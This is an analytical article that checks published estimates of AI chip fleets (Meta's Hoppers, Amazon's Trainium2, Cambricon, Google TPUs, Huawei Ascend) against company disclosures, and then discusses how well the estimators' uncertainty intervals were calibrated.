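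Meta could also have reached its larger goal of 600,000 H100-equivalents. Omdia's figures for Meta total 374,000 Hoppers and 173,000 MI300s. If each MI300 counts as one H100, that makes 547,000, and Meta's A100s and other chips would have needed to supply the remaining 53,000 H100-equivalents. If Meta bought 299,000 Hoppers in 2024 instead of 224,000, the total would be 622,000 without the A100s and other chips.

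### The 1.3 million target and 2026

Zuckerberg's next target, announced in January 2025 in a post quoted in TipRanks' *Meta to spend up to $65B in capex this year on AI*, was for Meta to end the year with more than 1.3 million "GPUs", with no mention of H100s. Fortune (2025) called this a significant increase on the company's goals for 2024, which compares one plan with another. If the earlier goal is the 600,000 H100-equivalents, the comparison also mixes units, because the 1.3 million GPUs could include A100s, which are slower than an H100, and Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

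The plan gives a rough idea of how many GPUs Meta had at the start of 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta plans $60-65bn capex on AI data center boom* also reported that Meta would add about 1 gigawatt of capacity that year. By Epoch AI's power figures, that is enough for about 440,000 to 480,000 Blackwells or 690,000 Hoppers. Subtracting these from 1.3 million leaves 610,000 to 860,000 GPUs of all kinds at the end of 2024. Omdia's estimate of 547,000 Hoppers and MI300s would fit the lower end if Meta also had at least 63,000 A100s and other GPUs. The range is too wide to show how many of the GPUs were Hoppers, and it would be higher if the gigawatt included cooling.

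Epoch AI puts Meta's 2025 capital expenditures at $72 billion, more than the planned $60 to $65 billion that Zuckerberg announced in January. The extra spending makes a large shortfall in GPUs less likely, but some of it may have gone to buildings, power equipment or higher prices.

Meta's announcements in early 2026 were again about future plans. In January it launched Meta Compute, an initiative for building AI infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Its deal with Nvidia for "millions" of GPUs was also a plan. Meta appears not to have published a count of the GPUs it owned at the end of either 2024 or 2025.

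### What the comparison is worth

Even a confirmed total of 350,000 would have been a weak test of Omdia's 2024 estimate. Zuckerberg had announced the target eleven months before Omdia's figures appeared, so the analysts could have used it to choose or check their number. The sum of their two estimates is within 7% of this widely published target, but that is only weak evidence of how accurate they would have been without it.

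Zuckerberg's announcement came after Omdia's estimate for 2023 but is a weak test of it. Meta had at least about 49,000 H100s by March 2024, based on its two Llama 3 clusters, and Zuckerberg's target implies that it had fewer than 350,000 at the start of that year. Omdia's estimate of 150,000 is between those limits, but an estimate of 75,000 or 300,000 would have been too.

None of the percentages in the table therefore counts as an error by Omdia, Bloomberg or Epoch AI. The case is better evidence of how company statements can be misread, since a careful research group and several news outlets took the same sentence about Meta's fleet as a purchase plan. The estimates can still be tested if Meta discloses how many Hoppers it owned at the end of 2024. A figure near 375,000 would favor Omdia, and one near 450,000 would favor the share based on Bloomberg's analysts.

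## Chips from Amazon, Google, Cambricon and Huawei

Unlike Meta, Amazon has stated how many chips it already had. Amazon (2026) reported in February that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which provides the clearest test of a chip estimate so far. The January estimate of 2.5 million by You and colleagues was 67% to 79% too high, a log error of +0.51 to +0.58.

Cambricon has also published a unit count, and it was lower than analysts had forecast. Google and Huawei have published no counts that could be used to check the estimates of their chips.

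### From two data centers to 2.5 million chips

Amazon designs Trainium chips for its own data centers and rents them out, so its shipments can't be estimated by dividing chip revenue by price, as Nvidia's can. Amazon's total spending doesn't help much either, because even a large error in the chip count would be a small share of it. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so the 1.1 million chip difference between the estimate and the disclosure would have cost about $4.4 billion, or 2% of the $215 billion Amazon spent on property and equipment in 2024 and 2025.

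You et al. started instead with two data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Canton, Mississippi. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, they estimated that New Carlisle had about 1 million Trainium2 chips and Canton had 300,000. They judged that these 1.3 million chips were about half of all Trainium2 chips, so their central estimate for the total was 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon's figure falls outside that range.

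The guess of one half combines two shares:

total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch AI gave each share its own range only after Amazon's disclosure. It estimated that 70% to 85% of Anthropic's chips were at the sites. The upper limit is based on a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly from before the sites opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. The range for Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips, 60% to 90%, is a rough guess. SemiAnalysis called Anthropic the only large outside user of the chips and said it needed more of them than Amazon's own services did.

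Errors in the two shares multiply. If each share is 10% too low, the estimated total is 1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9), or 1.23, times the correct total. The table shows the results at both ends of Epoch AI's ranges, first with the January count of chips at the two sites and then with a lower count that Epoch AI published later.

| Chips at the two sites | Sites' share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | Total Trainium2 |
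|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 70% | 60% | 3.10 million |
| 1.3 million | 85% | 90% | 1.70 million |
| 1.03 million | 70% | 60% | 2.45 million |
| 1.03 million | 85% | 90% | 1.35 million |

### Which step went wrong

The count of 1.3 million chips at the two sites was almost certainly too high. Even with both shares at their upper limits, it implies a total of 1.7 million. It would also leave only 100,000 to 200,000 Trainium2 chips everywhere else. If 15% of Anthropic's chips were outside the two sites, those would number about 230,000, excluding any chips Amazon used itself.

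The chip count for New Carlisle relied on Amazon's goal for the end of 2025. You and your colleagues knew that Amazon had not confirmed meeting the goal, but reasoned that the company must already have the chips because they arrive before they start running. Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle had 714,000 chips and Canton had 320,000, for a total of 1.03 million.

If that lower count is right, the two sites held 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million chips, and the guess of about half was also wrong. The count then accounts for +0.23 of the +0.58 log error, and the share for +0.35. But New Carlisle may have had fewer chips than Epoch AI now believes. Amazon's February release gave "500,000+" for Project Rainier, and Epoch AI says Amazon often uses that name for New Carlisle alone. With 500,000 chips there, the two sites would have held 59% of the total, and the count would account for +0.46 of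 the error and the share for +0.12.

Amazon's figure of 500,000 is a minimum and may be old, since Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* reported "nearly 500,000" chips for the same project in October 2025. Amazon's total therefore shows that the estimate was too high, but not which step contributed more to the error.

Some evidence available in January already suggested a share above one half. Amazon had reported that its Trainium2 business grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025 over the previous quarter, as the two sites were filling up. At that rate, 60% of the third quarter's revenue came from growth. If the two sites supplied all of the growth, they brought in at least 60% of the revenue, and You and colleagues noted that the sites' share may have risen further afterward. Dividing 1.3 million by 0.6 gives about 2.2 million chips. The researchers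 had a reason to use a share below 60%, because rental revenue leaves out chips that Amazon uses itself. But even an estimate of 2.2 million would have been more than 40% too high.

### A forecast from packaging capacity

Morgan Stanley came closer in February 2025, almost a year before Amazon's disclosure. It used packaging capacity to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips and 180,000 of the newer Trainium3 for 2025. You et al. cited this as 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, the higher number being for the case where Amazon used the Trainium3 wafers for Trainium2. They used the forecast as evidence against a very high total, but wrote that it "now looks like an underestimate".

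The forecast covers only 2025, while Amazon's figure also includes chips from 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Trainium2 production was about four times as high in 2025 as in 2024, so 1.1 million in 2025 implies 275,000 in 2024 and a total of 1.375 million. That is 2% to 8% below Amazon's figure. The 1.4 million version of the forecast implies a total of 1.75 million, which is 17% to 25% too high but much closer than 2.5 million.

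A count based on packaging covers every Trainium2 chip wherever it ends up, so it doesn't depend on guesses about Anthropic's share. But TSMC can change its allocations during the year, and packaged chips take time to reach a data center. A single forecast this close to the outcome may also have been lucky.

### Could "landed" explain the gap?

According to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Trainium2 the company's "fastest ramping chip launch ever" when he gave analysts the number. If "landed" meant that the chips were running, not just delivered, Amazon had received more than 1.4 million, and the January estimate was closer to the true total than it appears.

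In the January timeline, Amazon had already received 1.35 million Trainium2 chips by the middle of 2025 and passed 1.4 million in July. The delay between delivery and operation would have to be more than six months to explain the whole gap between that timeline and Amazon's statement. Epoch AI's longest assumed lag is two quarters.

The 1.4 million probably describes early February rather than December 31, so the January estimate was probably even further above the year-end total. In Epoch AI's revised timeline, about 25,000 Trainium2 chips a week arrived in the second half of 2025. At that rate, another 125,000 would have arrived in the five weeks after New Year. If "landed" meant delivered, the total at the end of 2025 was about 1.28 to 1.38 million, and the January estimate was 82% to 96% too high.

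In April, Amazon (2026) again used the word "landed", reporting that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the previous 12 months and that more than half were Trainium. Constellation Research's *AWS growth accelerates to 28% in Q1* changed "landed" to "deployed", so its readers would not have known that the chips might only have been delivered.

The April statement is also evidence against the January estimate. In the January timeline, Amazon received about 1.6 million Trainium2 chips between April and December 2025. Another quarter at the same pace would bring that to about 2.2 million, which exceeds Amazon's total of 2.1 million even before counting Nvidia's chips. The timeline Epoch AI adopted after Amazon's disclosure has about 890,000 in those nine months and would reach 1.2 million with another quarter. That is 58% of Amazon's total, consistent with "more than half". Epoch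 AI dates its revision to March 23, before the April statement, so the statement is a small test of the new timeline. The test is loose because Amazon's count includes every Trainium model and gives only minimums.

In the revised timeline, 300,000 Trainium2 chips arrived in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, for a total of 750,000. But Epoch AI also estimates that the two data centers alone held 750,000 by the middle of 2025. Both estimates can be right only if Amazon had no Trainium2 chips anywhere else. Either the estimate for the data centers is still too high, or more of the 1.4 million chips had arrived by then than the timeline shows.

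Amazon has not since given a number that would update the Trainium2 total. In July, it gave revenue for its chip business but no unit count (Amazon, 2026). In October, Jassy told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, but it includes Nvidia's chips.

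The error had a modest effect on the world total. Epoch AI counts 1.5 Trainium2 chips as one H100-equivalent, so 1.1 million extra chips added about 730,000 H100-equivalents to a total of more than 15 million, or about 5%. Estimates of Amazon's or Anthropic's computing power based on this data would have been much further off.

### Cambricon's audited year

Cambricon's shares trade in Shanghai, and its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, competes with Huawei's Ascend. Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report for 2025, shows revenue of 6.5 billion yuan, up 453% from the previous year. According to Epoch AI, the company made 127,673 units and sold 117,436 across all its products.

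Epoch AI had to estimate how many of those were small chips for edge devices, meaning equipment outside data centers:

- Cambricon's growth rates imply that it made 25,042 units in 2024 and sold 38,943.
- Outside estimates put Siyuan 590 shipments in 2024 at 25,000 to 26,000, so Epoch AI treats all 25,042 units as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 units sold as edge chips.
- Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip.
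- At that price, edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan in 2025 means about 7,204 chips.

Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s. Edge chips were about 6% of the units sold but 0.05% of revenue, so an analyst working from revenue alone would hardly notice them.

Goldman Sachs made forecasts for 2025 before the annual report came out. Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China’s NVIDIA Cambricon* reported a forecast of 145,000 chips shipped, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, reported 142,000 chips made. The first should be compared with sales and the second with production. The last row of the table assumes that Cambricon made as many edge chips as it sold.

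| Forecast for 2025 | Cambricon's figure | Difference | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145,000 shipped | 117,436 sold, all products | +23% | +0.21 |
| 145,000 shipped | 110,232 sold, without edge chips | +32% | +0.27 |
| 142,000 made | 127,673 made, all products | +11% | +0.11 |
| 142,000 made | about 120,500 made, without edge chips | +18% | +0.16 |

Goldman's forecasts were too high in every row. Excluding edge chips makes the errors larger. If edge chips became cheaper in 2025, Cambricon sold more of them and even fewer Siyuan 590s. The shipment forecast was further off than the production forecast because Cambricon made about 10,000 more units than it sold.

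A rise in price could explain much of the error. Epoch AI calculates that the average Siyuan 590 sold for about 46,600 yuan in 2024 and 58,800 yuan in 2025. It suggests that ByteDance, probably the main buyer in 2024, had negotiated a steep discount, and that demand rose after the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. A forecast based on Cambricon's actual 2025 revenue and the 2024 price would have been about 139,000 chips, which is close to both of Goldman's numbers, although Goldman has not published the model behind them.

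Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and their successor, the 690. The company's next annual report could provide a check on this target. Epoch AI's summary table assigns all 500,000 chips to those two models. Using that figure for them instead of 300,000 could make Bloomberg's report look like a large overestimate even if it was correct.

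### Google's revision on expert advice

Google does not publish how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI is fairly confident about how much Google paid Broadcom for them in 2025, because three ways of estimating it gave between $11 billion and $13 billion. The number of chips is much harder to estimate, since it depends on which TPUs Google bought. At Epoch AI's median prices, $12 billion would buy 4.4 million of the small v5e chips or 1 million of the powerful v7. One research firm estimated the v7's price at $8,000 instead of Epoch AI's $12,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

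On January 29, 2026, Epoch AI revised the TPU model after feedback from experts, now assuming that production switches quickly from one generation to the next. In the revised model, the v5e is gone by the end of 2024, and its successor, the v6e, is dominant by early 2025. Epoch AI also lowered the assumed range for Broadcom's profit margin in recent years from 50–70% to 50–65%.

These changes raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, while the number of chips rose by only 5% and their total cost by 3%. Google's spending limits how much the total cost can change. Newer chips are more expensive, so the same money buys fewer of them, but each is much more powerful. The lower margin increases the number of chips, because moving the middle of its range from 60% to 57.5% lowers the price from 2.5 to 2.35 times the production cost, enough to buy about 6% more. After both changes,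 the average TPU in the model was about 29% more powerful than before.

The revision can't count as a test, because nobody knows the true number. If the experts were right, the first version missed about a quarter of Google's TPU computing power; otherwise, the revision introduced an error. Epoch AI did not name the experts, so readers can't tell whether they had seen production figures or had read the same analyst reports as everyone else. The estimated production mix also relied heavily on conversations with experts, so further agreement from experts would add little independent support. At most, the size of the change shows how strongly the result depends on assumptions about the mix.

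On an earnings call in 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion that margins on custom AI chips had fallen to 45–50%. Epoch AI takes his answer to mean about 60–65%. At a 62.5% margin, the same spending buys 12% fewer chips than at 57.5%. Tan's answer fits the middle of the old range better than the middle of the new one, but he was describing margins in early 2026, and they may have been lower in the years the model covers. His answer also gives no evidence about the production mix, which had the larger effect on computing power.

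### Huawei's missing count

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. They cover two main chips, the 910B and the more powerful 910C. The last column converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents of computing power, using the averages in Epoch AI's model, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
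| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given | at least 230,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |

Epoch AI based its 910C figure on SemiAnalysis's more detailed work, so their near match doesn't corroborate either number. Bernstein's total is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but it implies about 30% less computing power because it assumes fewer 910Cs. For 2024, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both put 910B production at 450,000, while the Financial Times reported 200,000.

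Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, but Huawei also used imported memory and dies from TSMC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis describes a stockpile of TSMC dies that it expected to run out within nine months. If most of the 2025 chips used those dies, the low and high estimates could both be roughly right about different sets of chips. If all the sources counted the same chips, either the Commerce Department or SemiAnalysis must be off by at least a factor of two.

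SemiAnalysis also estimates that China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, could make millions of Ascend dies with less than half of its advanced capacity. This makes a high total possible, but it doesn't show how many finished chips Huawei produced.

No known company disclosure shows which of these estimates is closest. Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange and appears to have published no count of its 2025 Ascend production. The Commerce Department's figure is also an outside estimate, and the department administers the export controls on Huawei, so it has an interest in how well they seem to work. If Huawei announced a total, that could rule out 200,000 or 800,000, but a rounded number might not show whether Bernstein or SemiAnalysis was closer. For that, Huawei would have to report the 910B and the 910C separately and say whether it included chips with dies from TSMC.

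## Were the intervals wide enough?

Amazon's count of its Trainium2 chips was below the range that You and colleagues had considered plausible a month earlier. Even well-calibrated 90% intervals miss one time in ten, so the miss could have been bad luck, or the range could have been too narrow. To tell which, we would need to compare many intervals with stated probabilities against later disclosures, and very few such comparisons are possible for chip estimates.

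### Estimates without intervals

Most commercial analysts publish a single number without a range, so readers can measure its error but not its calibration. For example, Omdia's sum for four cloud companies was 25% below Nvidia's count. An interval within a factor of 1.2 of Omdia's figure would have missed Nvidia's count, while a factor of 1.5 would have included it. Because Omdia gave no interval, readers can't tell whether its analysts were overconfident or knew they might be off by a quarter. Goldman Sachs's forecasts for Cambricon have the same problem.

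Morgan Stanley forecast 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. The two figures describe different uses of the same wafers, and neither has a probability attached, so they don't form an interval. That leaves Epoch AI as the only estimator in these cases whose intervals can be scored.

### How to score an interval

Coverage is the share of an estimator's intervals that contain the disclosed value (hits, as opposed to misses).

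The disclosed value's percentile in the estimator's distribution shows how far the value was from the center, which a record of hits and misses leaves out. A disclosed value at the 30th percentile means that the estimator gave a 30% chance to a number that low or lower. Over many cases, a good estimator's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they pile up near both ends, the intervals are too narrow, and if they cluster around 50, the intervals are too wide.

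Coverage alone can also reward useless answers, because an interval from zero to a billion chips always hits. The interval score penalizes width as well as misses. For an interval from *L* to *U* that should contain the true value *x* with probability 1 − α, the score is:

score = (*U* − *L*) + (2/α) × (*L* − *x*) if *x* is below *L*, or + (2/α) × (*x* − *U*) if *x* is above *U*

When the interval contains the true value, the score is just the interval's width, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses adds 20 times as much to the score as a unit of width. Estimators therefore do best by reporting the interval they actually believe. Lowering *L* by one unit always adds one to the width, but it cuts the penalty by about 20 whenever the true value lies below the interval. The two effects balance if that happens one time in 20, so an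 estimator should expect the best score with *L* at the 5th percentile. The same reasoning puts *U* at the 95th.

Like the log error, the scores below use natural logarithms, here of *L*, *U* and *x*. If the disclosed value falls within an interval from 0.8 to 1.25 million, the score is ln(1.25 ÷ 0.8), or 0.45. If the company instead discloses 1.5 million, a penalty of 20 × ln(1.5 ÷ 1.25), or 3.65, raises the score to 4.1.

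An interval can be converted into percentiles only by assuming a shape for the distribution. The percentiles here are calculated by assuming that the logarithm of the chip count follows a bell curve. Epoch AI treats uncertainty about Nvidia's prices the same way.

### The range around 2.5 million

You et al. gave a range of 2 to 3 million chips around a central estimate of 2.5 million, but attached no probability to it. The Trainium2 rows in Epoch AI's January 28, 2026 data also total 2.5 million. They have no percentiles, only a note that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

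The range excludes Amazon's 1.4 to 1.5 million, but how bad the miss is depends on the probability the researchers attached to the range, which they didn't state. If they meant a 90% interval, a count of 1.4 million or less had about one chance in 100,000 under the bell curve, and the interval score is 7.5. An interval from 250,000 to 25 million chips would have scored better, at 4.6, despite being almost uninformative. If they meant a 50% interval, the matching 90% interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.0 million, and Amazon's figure is just below its lower limit.

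Epoch AI's usual interval, a factor of 1.5 in each direction, would not have been wide enough either. It would have run from 1.7 to 3.75 million, and including 1.4 million would have required a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI warned readers that it had less confidence in its Trainium estimates than in any others, but the warning can't be scored because it had no numbers.

Epoch AI seems to have added percentiles for Trainium2 soon after January 28. In that day's data, 115 of the 127 rows had percentiles, and the other twelve were eight rows for Trainium2 and four for older Amazon chips. The number of rows with percentiles is 123 in a copy of the documentation whose download files are dated February 12, which matches the addition of the eight Trainium2 rows. Amazon published its disclosure on February 5, so the Trainium2 percentiles can't count as a test made in advance unless a copy from before that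 date includes them.

Epoch AI's later reconstruction has a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. A total of 1.4 million falls inside that interval, at about the 8th or 9th percentile, and the score is 0.7. This hit is only a reconciliation, and it becomes uncertain if Amazon's figure has the 10% error bars that Epoch AI suggests, because 10% below 1.4 million is 1.26 million, which is below the interval.

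The inputs to the reconstruction also show why an interval needs a stated probability. For the data center in Canton, Epoch AI started from an 80% interval that extends by a factor of 1.5 each way. A 90% interval extends 1.28 times as far on a log scale, so the factor becomes 1.5^1.28, or 1.68. Around a central estimate of 320,000 chips, the 90% interval is about 190,000 to 540,000. A reader who took "a factor of 1.5" for a 90% interval would have expected 213,000 to 480,000.

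The January estimate counted a million chips at New Carlisle. With that number fixed, the other ranges in the reconstruction would not have brought the estimate down to 1.4 million. The lowest count for Canton and the highest values for the two shares still give (1,000,000 + 190,000) ÷ (0.85 × 0.90), or 1.56 million. The reconstruction reaches 1.4 million because it allows for as few as 500,000 chips at New Carlisle.

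### Adding up Nvidia's quarters

Epoch AI's intervals for Nvidia are much narrower than a factor of 1.5. For the third quarter of 2024, the January 28 data has a median of 791,332 Hoppers, a 5th percentile of 675,899 and a 95th percentile of 930,021. Each percentile differs from the median by a factor of about 1.17.

Jensen Huang's totals cover several years, so checking the estimates against them requires an interval for the sum of all the quarters. Adding up the quarterly limits gives the right interval only if the errors move together, so that when one quarter is at its 5th percentile, all the others are too. For the 14 Hopper rows, the 5th percentiles add up to 3.64 million and the 95th percentiles to 5.09 million.

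Adding the limits of quarterly intervals makes the interval for the total too wide if the quarterly errors are independent. Suppose an analyst estimates sales of 100,000 chips in each of two quarters, with a 90% interval of 80,000 to 120,000 for each. Adding the limits gives 160,000 to 240,000. But independent errors often partly cancel, and the chance that both quarters are at or below their 5th percentiles is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 90% interval for the total extends √(20,000² + 20,000²), or about 28,000, each way. The interval from adding the limits extends 40,000 each way and would contain the true total about 98% of the time.

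Epoch AI's figures for Huawei show a mild version of this. The lower limits of its 2025 rows add up to 437,000 H100-equivalents, and the upper limits add up to 640,000. Its 90% interval for the whole year is 450,000 to 620,000, about a sixth narrower. Adding the quarterly limits for each chip is reasonable because the quarterly rows are identical, as if the researchers had divided annual figures by four. The interval for the whole year is probably narrower because it combines two chips whose errors are partly independent.

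Nvidia's errors should be closer to moving together than to being independent, because much of the uncertainty is about price, and a wrong price affects many quarters at once. If Hoppers sold for $25,000 on average in 2024 instead of the assumed $28,300, the model undercounts them in all four quarters. One compromise for Hopper is to treat errors as shared within a calendar year and independent between years, because Epoch AI sets a price range for each year. Blackwell has one price range per chip model, so the corresponding compromise is to treat errors as shared within the B200 and within the B300.

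The table compares these assumptions using Huang's rounded totals. It also includes the two Trainium2 ranges, with the January range taken as a 90% interval. Counts are in millions of chips.

| Estimate | Errors across quarters | 90% interval | Disclosed | Result | Percentile of disclosed value | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, January 2026 | Move together | 3.64 to 5.09 | 4.0 | Hit | 23rd | 0.3 |
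| | Shared within a year | 3.87 to 4.82 | 4.0 | Hit | 13th | 0.2 |
| | Independent | 4.08 to 4.57 | 4.0 | Miss | 1st | 0.5 |
| Blackwell, January 2026 | Move together | 2.17 to 2.97 | 3.0 | Miss, narrowly | 96th | 0.5 |
| | Shared within a chip model | 2.27 to 2.85 | 3.0 | Miss | 99th | 1.2 |
| | Independent | 2.39 to 2.71 | 3.0 | Miss | Above the 99.9th | 2.2 |
| Trainium2, January 2026 | Does not apply | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.4 | Miss | Far below the 1st | 7.5 |
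| Trainium2, reconstruction | Does not apply | 1.3 to 2.7 | 1.4 | Hit | 8th or 9th | 0.7 |

Only the January range for Trainium2 was set before the disclosure used to test it. The Hopper ranges contained the disclosed figures, but this is almost no evidence that they were well calibrated, because the prices used in the estimates were based partly on Huang's total.

The Blackwell misses are more informative, because knowing the answer should make a miss less likely. Even the widest interval ends just below Huang's figure of 3 million packages. But because of rounding, the true total could be as low as 2.75 million, which is inside that interval, so this is a definite miss only if Huang rounded down.

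Epoch AI's own description of its Blackwell prices suggests that the interval was too narrow. It said that $35,000 to $40,000 would be a reasonable range for the middle 50% of possible B200 prices. On the bell curve, that implies a 90% interval of about $31,800 to $44,000, so the model's range of $33,000 to $42,000 would contain the true price only about 78% of the time. Widening the price ranges of both Blackwell chips to match would raise the upper limit for the total from 2.97 million to roughly 3.1 million, enough to include 3 million.

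A range within a factor of 1.5 of the Blackwell median would have run from 1.7 to 3.8 million and easily contained Huang's number. Scoring the estimate by Epoch AI's general description of its intervals would therefore count it as a hit, even though Huang's number falls outside the range given by the published percentiles.

### How little a few cases can prove

Suppose an estimator publishes 90% intervals for five numbers that companies later disclose. A hit is a disclosed number that falls inside its interval. The table shows how often each number of hits would occur if the intervals' true coverage were 90%, and if it were only 60%, assuming the five cases are independent.

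| Hits in five | True coverage 90% | True coverage 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 8% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 3 | 7% | 35% |
| 2 or fewer | 1% | 32% |

A well-calibrated estimator would get three or fewer of the five intervals right about 8% of the time, and an estimator whose intervals were much too narrow would get all five right about as often. Even getting four right is only slightly more likely for the well-calibrated estimator than for the one with narrow intervals.

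With 20 cases, we could distinguish 90% coverage from 60% fairly well by checking whether at least 16 disclosed figures fall inside their estimated intervals. A well-calibrated estimator, with 90% coverage, would miss that cutoff about 4% of the time, and one with 60% coverage would reach it about 5% of the time. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% with similar reliability would take around 130 cases, and companies have been disclosing chip counts too slowly to provide that many.

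There has been one prior test of an Epoch AI range so far, and the range missed. A miss is four times as likely from an estimator with 60% coverage as from one with 90%. If the January range was a 90% interval, someone who initially considered the two coverage rates equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at 80%. Including the Nvidia totals gives one hit in three, using the widest intervals and Huang's rounded numbers. A well-calibrated estimator would do that badly about 3% of the time. This calculation overstates the case against Epoch AI because the Blackwell miss may be due to rounding and the two Nvidia results aren't independent, since they come from one model that divides the same revenue between them.

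More cases may come from estimates Epoch AI published in September 2026. They include 90% intervals for the computing power used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, along with every intermediate quantity in Epoch AI's models. If all five disclosed comparable figures, the table above would apply to the results, except that the five cases would not be fully independent because of errors in shared inputs.

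When no company discloses shipments, comparing analysts' estimates provides a weaker check. Epoch AI's lower limits for Huawei's 910C in 2025 add up to 500,000 chips, and its upper limits add up to 700,000. Bloomberg's figure of about 300,000 and Bernstein's 350,000 are both well below this range. Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis here, but a 90% interval that excludes two of the three published estimates allows little chance that SemiAnalysis was wrong. Epoch AI calls these intervals "relatively unprincipled" in its data notes and asks readers not to take them too literally.

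### Physical constants

Physicists have published numbers with stated uncertainties for much longer, and later measurements often show how good those uncertainties were. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) checked this for constants such as the speed of light. The uncertainties given for recommended values shrank over the years, yet new values often fell outside the range given for earlier ones.

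Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| ÷ √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two measurements and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their standard uncertainties. If the uncertainties are right and the errors follow a bell curve, *z* exceeds 2 in 4.6% of pairs. The last column below is the value of *z* that covered 95% of pairs, divided by 1.96, the value that should have covered them. This ratio is how many times larger the stated uncertainties needed to be.

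| Measurements | Pairs with *z* above 2 | Factor needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 4.6% | 1.0 |
| Properties of stable particles | 9% | 1.3 |
| Medical research | 18% | 1.8 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 2.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 3.7 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 4.6 |

For physical constants, disagreements beyond two standard uncertainties were almost five times as common as expected. Almost 8% of pairs had a *z* above 5, compared with fewer than one in a million under a bell curve.

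A bell curve makes the Trainium2 miss a one-in-100,000 event, mostly because bell curves describe large errors badly. For the January range to reach 1.4 million, its lower side would have had to extend 2.6 times as far from the central estimate on a log scale. That is more widening than ranges in medical or particle research typically needed but less than ranges for physical constants did, so the miss was large but not extraordinary by the standards of other fields.

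Bailey attributes large disagreements mostly to systematic effects that researchers hadn't anticipated. For example, during the first years of a particle collider near Geneva, nobody considered that local trains were disturbing its measurements. Current leaking from the rails flowed through the machine and altered its magnetic field. Collecting more of the same data would not have revealed this. Similarly, running more simulations with New Carlisle fixed at a million chips would have smoothed the distribution around the wrong total.

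The laboratory comparisons had the worst results, and they are the closest parallel to a prior test, because each laboratory measures the same sample or standard without knowing the expected answer or what the others found. In nuclear and particle physics, researchers usually know earlier results, and Bailey notes that this may influence theirs. The laboratories also varied widely in quality and worked in many fields, so blinding may not explain all of the difference. But even comparisons among national laboratories, which maintain the official measurement standards, had a *z* above 2 in 23% of pairs. Skilled people measuring physical samples blind still gave uncertainties that were too small. Chip analysts have to work from revenue, prices and satellite images, so their untested intervals are probably too narrow as well.

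## Did the errors run in the same direction?

Only four errors have a definite sign. Two of those estimates were too high and two were too low. If most errors had the same sign, a reader could correct the next estimate by scaling it up or down, but the record so far doesn't justify that. Wider intervals would leave room for larger errors, but they wouldn't fix estimates that are usually too high or usually too low.

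### The errors side by side

The first log error in each row compares the estimate with the company's stated figure or, if the company's wording allows a range, with the middle of that range. For Cambricon, it uses sales excluding edge chips. The numbers in parentheses are the log errors at the two ends of the disclosed range.

| Case | Estimate | Disclosed range | Log error | Method | Type of comparison |
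|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to October 2025, Epoch AI | 4.30 million | 3.5 to 4.5 million | +0.07 (−0.05 to +0.21) | Revenue and prices | Reconciliation |
| Blackwell to October 2025, Epoch AI | 2.54 million | 2.75 to 3.25 million | −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.08) | Revenue and prices | Reconciliation |
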